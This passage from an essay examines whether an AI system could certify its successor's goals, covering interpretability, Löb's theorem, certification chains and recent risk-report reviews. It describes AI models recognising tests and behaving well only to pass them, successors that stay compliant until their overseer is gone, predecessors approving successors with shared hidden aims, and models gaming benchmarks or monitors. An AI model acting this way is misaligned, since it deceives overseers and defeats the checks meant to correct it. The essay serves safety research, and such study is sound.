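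The experiment with misaligned instructions comes closest to testing a goal. The researchers told the model to give wrong final answers, then trained it as before. The model learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win the judge's approval. The researchers describe this as a relatively mild test, since the bad aim came from a prompt and not from earlier training. A model with a hidden aim of its own could also have learned to give correct answers to earn the reward, and its scores would have looked the same.

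## An AI certifying its own successor

The verifier in the theorems only exchanges messages with a prover, but a predecessor may also have its successor's weights and training record. It may be able to copy the successor, reset it, and run it in invented situations. It may also have influenced the successor's design. These advantages all help, but less than one might hope.

### Weights, records, copies and design

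The successor's weights are unlabelled numbers. A trillion weights written out as text would fill about three million context windows of a million tokens each (a context window is the text a model can take in at once). The predecessor therefore has to rely on tools that summarise what the weights do.

Interpretability tools have already caught something that tests missed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate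 may have been higher. The researchers also had a specific suspicion to test, whereas an AI certifying its successor would need to find aims that nobody has thought to look for.

Two leading teams in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda and colleagues announced the change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An AI that certified its successor on this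 basis would be relying on them as a primary line of defence.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights alone, using less computation than running the network on random inputs. The algorithm is accurate on average over randomly chosen weights, but training makes a successor's weights far from random. ARC plans to track how structure develops in the weights during training. A predecessor that ran the training would be in a good position to do this, but nobody can do it yet.

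Resetting the successor stops it from adjusting one answer to match another, but it doesn't remove a disposition stored in the weights. Suppose the successor will behave well until it sees convincing evidence that its predecessor has shut down. Every copy will follow that policy without having to remember or coordinate anything. The predecessor can show thousands of copies fake evidence of a shutdown, but if the successor can tell fake evidence from real, every copy will pass.

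Giving the predecessor a say in the design might help most, because it could require a successor that is easy to check, such as one that does all its reasoning in readable text. Recent models are moving away from this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who insisted on readable reasoning might have to give up some of this ability, much as the models trained to write checkable maths solutions lost some accuracy. Enforcing the rule through training is also risky, because training that penalises whatever a monitor flags also favours bad reasoning that the monitor misses.

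### The missing honest prover

Completeness guarantees that an honest prover with a proof can get a true claim accepted, but an honest successor may not have a proof. Nothing in its training requires it to contain an accurate description of its own goals, and training shapes what it says about itself just as it shapes its other outputs. A misaligned successor may understand its goals better, but it has a reason to withhold the evidence.

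Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the predecessor starts out 90% confident that the successor has the intended goals:

| What the successor does | Chance if its goals are good | Chance if they are bad | Predecessor's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that its goals are good | 100% | 99% | 90.1% |
| Produces a certificate that is hard to forge | 50% | 1% | 99.8% |
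| Fails to produce the certificate | 50% | 99% | 82.0% |

The statement is almost worthless as evidence, because a bad successor would make it too. The certificate is strong evidence that a successor is good, but its absence is only weak evidence that the successor is bad, because half of the good successors can't produce one either. A conservative checker would reject that half. If no good successor could produce a certificate, the checker would reject every candidate.

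The predecessor could search the successor's weights for evidence without the successor's cooperation. But it would then have to find the certificate as well as check it, and the argument starts from the fact that checking can be much easier than finding. The predecessor could also give the search to another AI system. If the check is sound, that system's motives wouldn't matter, so the company could use one it distrusted, but the system would still need a precise statement to prove.

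### Who vouches for the predecessor

The theorems assume an honest verifier, but developers can't assume that a predecessor is honest, because it is also an AI system whose goals somebody had to check.

If the certificate is a formal proof, the predecessor's trustworthiness hardly matters, because developers can run the proof through their own checker. But a judgment such as "I examined the successor and found its goals acceptable" is only as trustworthy as the predecessor's aims, since a predecessor with a hidden aim could approve a successor that shares it.

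An AI could also pass on a flaw to its successor without planning to. ARC distinguishes an AI that makes the world good by its user's eventual judgment from one that influences the user to judge the world favourably. It regards telling the two apart as a real technical problem. A predecessor with a slight tendency to influence its user's judgment in this way might see nothing wrong with a successor that had the same tendency.

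AI systems already take part in such assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the company's own models and includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. If Claude points out an error, people can confirm it whatever Claude's aims are. Its approval is harder to rely on, because people have to trust the honesty of a model from the same family as those being assessed.

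### Checking each proof and trusting every proof

Even if the predecessor is honest, the goals are stated precisely, and both systems reason by formal proof, logic still limits one kind of certificate.

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of whole numbers, and set theory is much stronger. For example, set theory proves Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach 0 eventually, although they can grow enormous first. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this theorem.

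PA can still prove that a given text is a valid proof of Goodstein's theorem in set theory, since that takes only a finite, mechanical check. But to get from there to the theorem itself, PA would also need the principle that whatever set theory proves about whole numbers is true. PA can't prove this principle. The principle implies that set theory never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that PA never does either, since set theory proves everything PA does. So if PA proved the principle, it would also prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can do that.

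A weaker theory can check each proof a stronger one produces, but it cannot in general prove that the stronger theory is sound. The same limit applies to proof assistants, because any proof that a kernel is consistent has to assume something the kernel's own logic cannot prove.

### Löb's theorem and the water tank

Using the same theory for both systems does not remove the difficulty, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be PA or a stronger theory whose axioms a program can list, and let S be any statement. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. The proof is short:

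1. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining these two facts gives S. So T can show that if it proves L, it proves S.
3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then S". That is L itself, so T has proved L.
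4. T can confirm that it has proved L. By the meaning of L, S follows.

So T can vouch in advance for its proofs of a statement only if it can prove the statement anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves successors that use the same kind of reasoning and goals as it does, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. For example, suppose an AI controls the valves of a water tank and opens a valve only after proving in T that this is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, and reasons like this:

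- The successor will open a valve only if it has proved in T that opening it is safe.
- Whatever T proves is true.
- So any valve the successor opens will be safe to open.

The argument fails at the second line. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that valve 7 is safe to open, then it is safe" only if T proves that valve 7 is safe to open. The predecessor needs this statement for every valve, including the dangerous ones, so it can't complete the proof.

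The predecessor can still check the successor's proofs one at a time. For any given text, T can prove "if this text is a proof in T that valve 7 is safe to open, then it is safe". If the text is a valid proof, T can prove that the valve is safe by the same steps. If it isn't, T can prove that the text is not a valid proof. The obstacle arises only if the predecessor tries to approve in advance every proof the successor might find. It can avoid the obstacle by checking each proof before a valve opens, but then it has to remain available to do the checking.

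This doesn't rule out a mind having good reason to trust a cleverer one. Löb's theorem is about what a formal theory can prove, and the obstacle arises for agents that act only on such proofs. Mathematicians rely on set theory without a proof of its consistency from weaker assumptions, and neural networks don't choose their actions by proving theorems. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares acknowledge in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proof. They study formal proof because it was the best formal model they had of how an agent could reason about a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail.

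### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. The successor may still be more capable, because it can have more computing power and find longer proofs. But after ten handovers, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

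A method called parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory gets an extra symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also gets a new rule: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement holds for κ − 1. In the tank example, an agent now acts only after proving "the tank will not overflow in the next κ steps". The handover works as follows:

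1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the predecessor knows that the successor will act only after proving the statement for κ. The new rule gives it for κ − 1.
3. The predecessor checks the handover step itself. That step and the κ − 1 steps after it make κ steps, so the predecessor has its proof.

The successor can use the same argument to approve the next agent. Someone outside the system can see that the conclusion holds for every number κ, so the tank never overflows.

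This method suits goals of the form "X never happens" but doesn't work for "X eventually happens". Unlimited trust in successors would be undesirable for the second kind of goal because of the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares discuss. In the paradox, an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. If it could fully trust successors like itself, it might reason that it can wait today, because tomorrow's agent will either press the button or hand over to one that will. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

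Later work has extended these results. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a related method into the proof assistant HOL4, but they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of enormous sets. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so limiting an agent's computing power does not by itself remove the obstacle.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, uses probability instead of proof. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, improves them over time, and learns to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement at least a 90% chance, it gives the statement at least about a 90% chance now. But this is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the guarantee covers the accuracy of beliefs but not the choice of goals.

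Löb's theorem would start to matter to a predecessor only once someone had written a formal specification and built systems that act on proofs, which is a distant prospect in 2026. Even then, the predecessor could prove many useful facts about the successor's program without endorsing the successor's reasoning. For example, it could prove that an outer filter deletes a forbidden command regardless of which theory the system inside the filter uses.

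### Fifty small steps

A company could try to keep the gap between verifier and system small by building a chain of systems, each slightly stronger than the last and certified by it. Each check should be easier, but there will be more of them. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a bad successor. The chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chain goes wrong about 39% of the time. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk at each step would have to be no more than about 1 in 5,000.

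Shorter steps help only if the risk of each step falls faster than its length. If one big step has a 20% risk, ten small steps at 2% each have a total risk of about 18%, which is barely lower. At 0.2% each, the total would be about 2%. When an AI checks its successor's goals, nobody has measured how the risk changes with the size of the gap between them. In the oversight games between a Guard and a Houdini, extra steps sometimes made oversight worse.

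The errors probably wouldn't be independent. Successive models from one company share training data, methods and inspection tools, so they are likely to miss the same things. In the extreme case, all 50 checks use one method that has a 1% chance of being unable to detect the relevant flaw. The chain then fails 1% of the time instead of 39%, but the 50 approvals provide no more evidence than one. Errors could also become more likely along the chain if later systems are better at hiding their aims. Once a bad system is approved, it becomes the next verifier and can approve other bad systems on purpose.

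Outside audits could correct some of these mistakes. Suppose an audit at each step has a 50% chance of exposing a bad system already in charge, and developers then restore a good one. After the 50 steps, the chance that a bad system is in charge is only about 2%, but the chance that one was in charge at some point is still 39%. Audits help a great deal if the harm is reversible, and much less if a single bad system can do permanent damage, such as tampering with the audits or with the saved copies developers would restore.

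Small differences can also add up without any outright mistake. If each system certifies only that its successor's goals are close to its own, 50 small shifts in the same direction could leave the last system's goals far from the first's. Comparing every successor with the original specification would prevent this, but only if such a specification exists.

### What Anthropic and its reviewers could establish

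Anthropic's August report shows what a leading company can currently offer in place of a certificate. It argues that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely", for four reasons: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained its current models, and an alignment assessment of those models. The argument from earlier models resembles a chain of certification, since it carries confidence from one generation to the next. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a small increase in scale could change behaviour a lot.

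METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

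The effect of test recognition on such evidence was already in dispute. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with it mainly because the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would work against human control or try to take over. Good scores on companies' alignment benchmarks don't settle the question, because the models may have learned in training to game those tests.

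A chain of certified systems needs a first member that people have good reason to trust. Jurkovic and colleagues give a reason to think that the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that reason doesn't carry over to a more capable successor. The limits on capability may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after the company had shared extensive non-public data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
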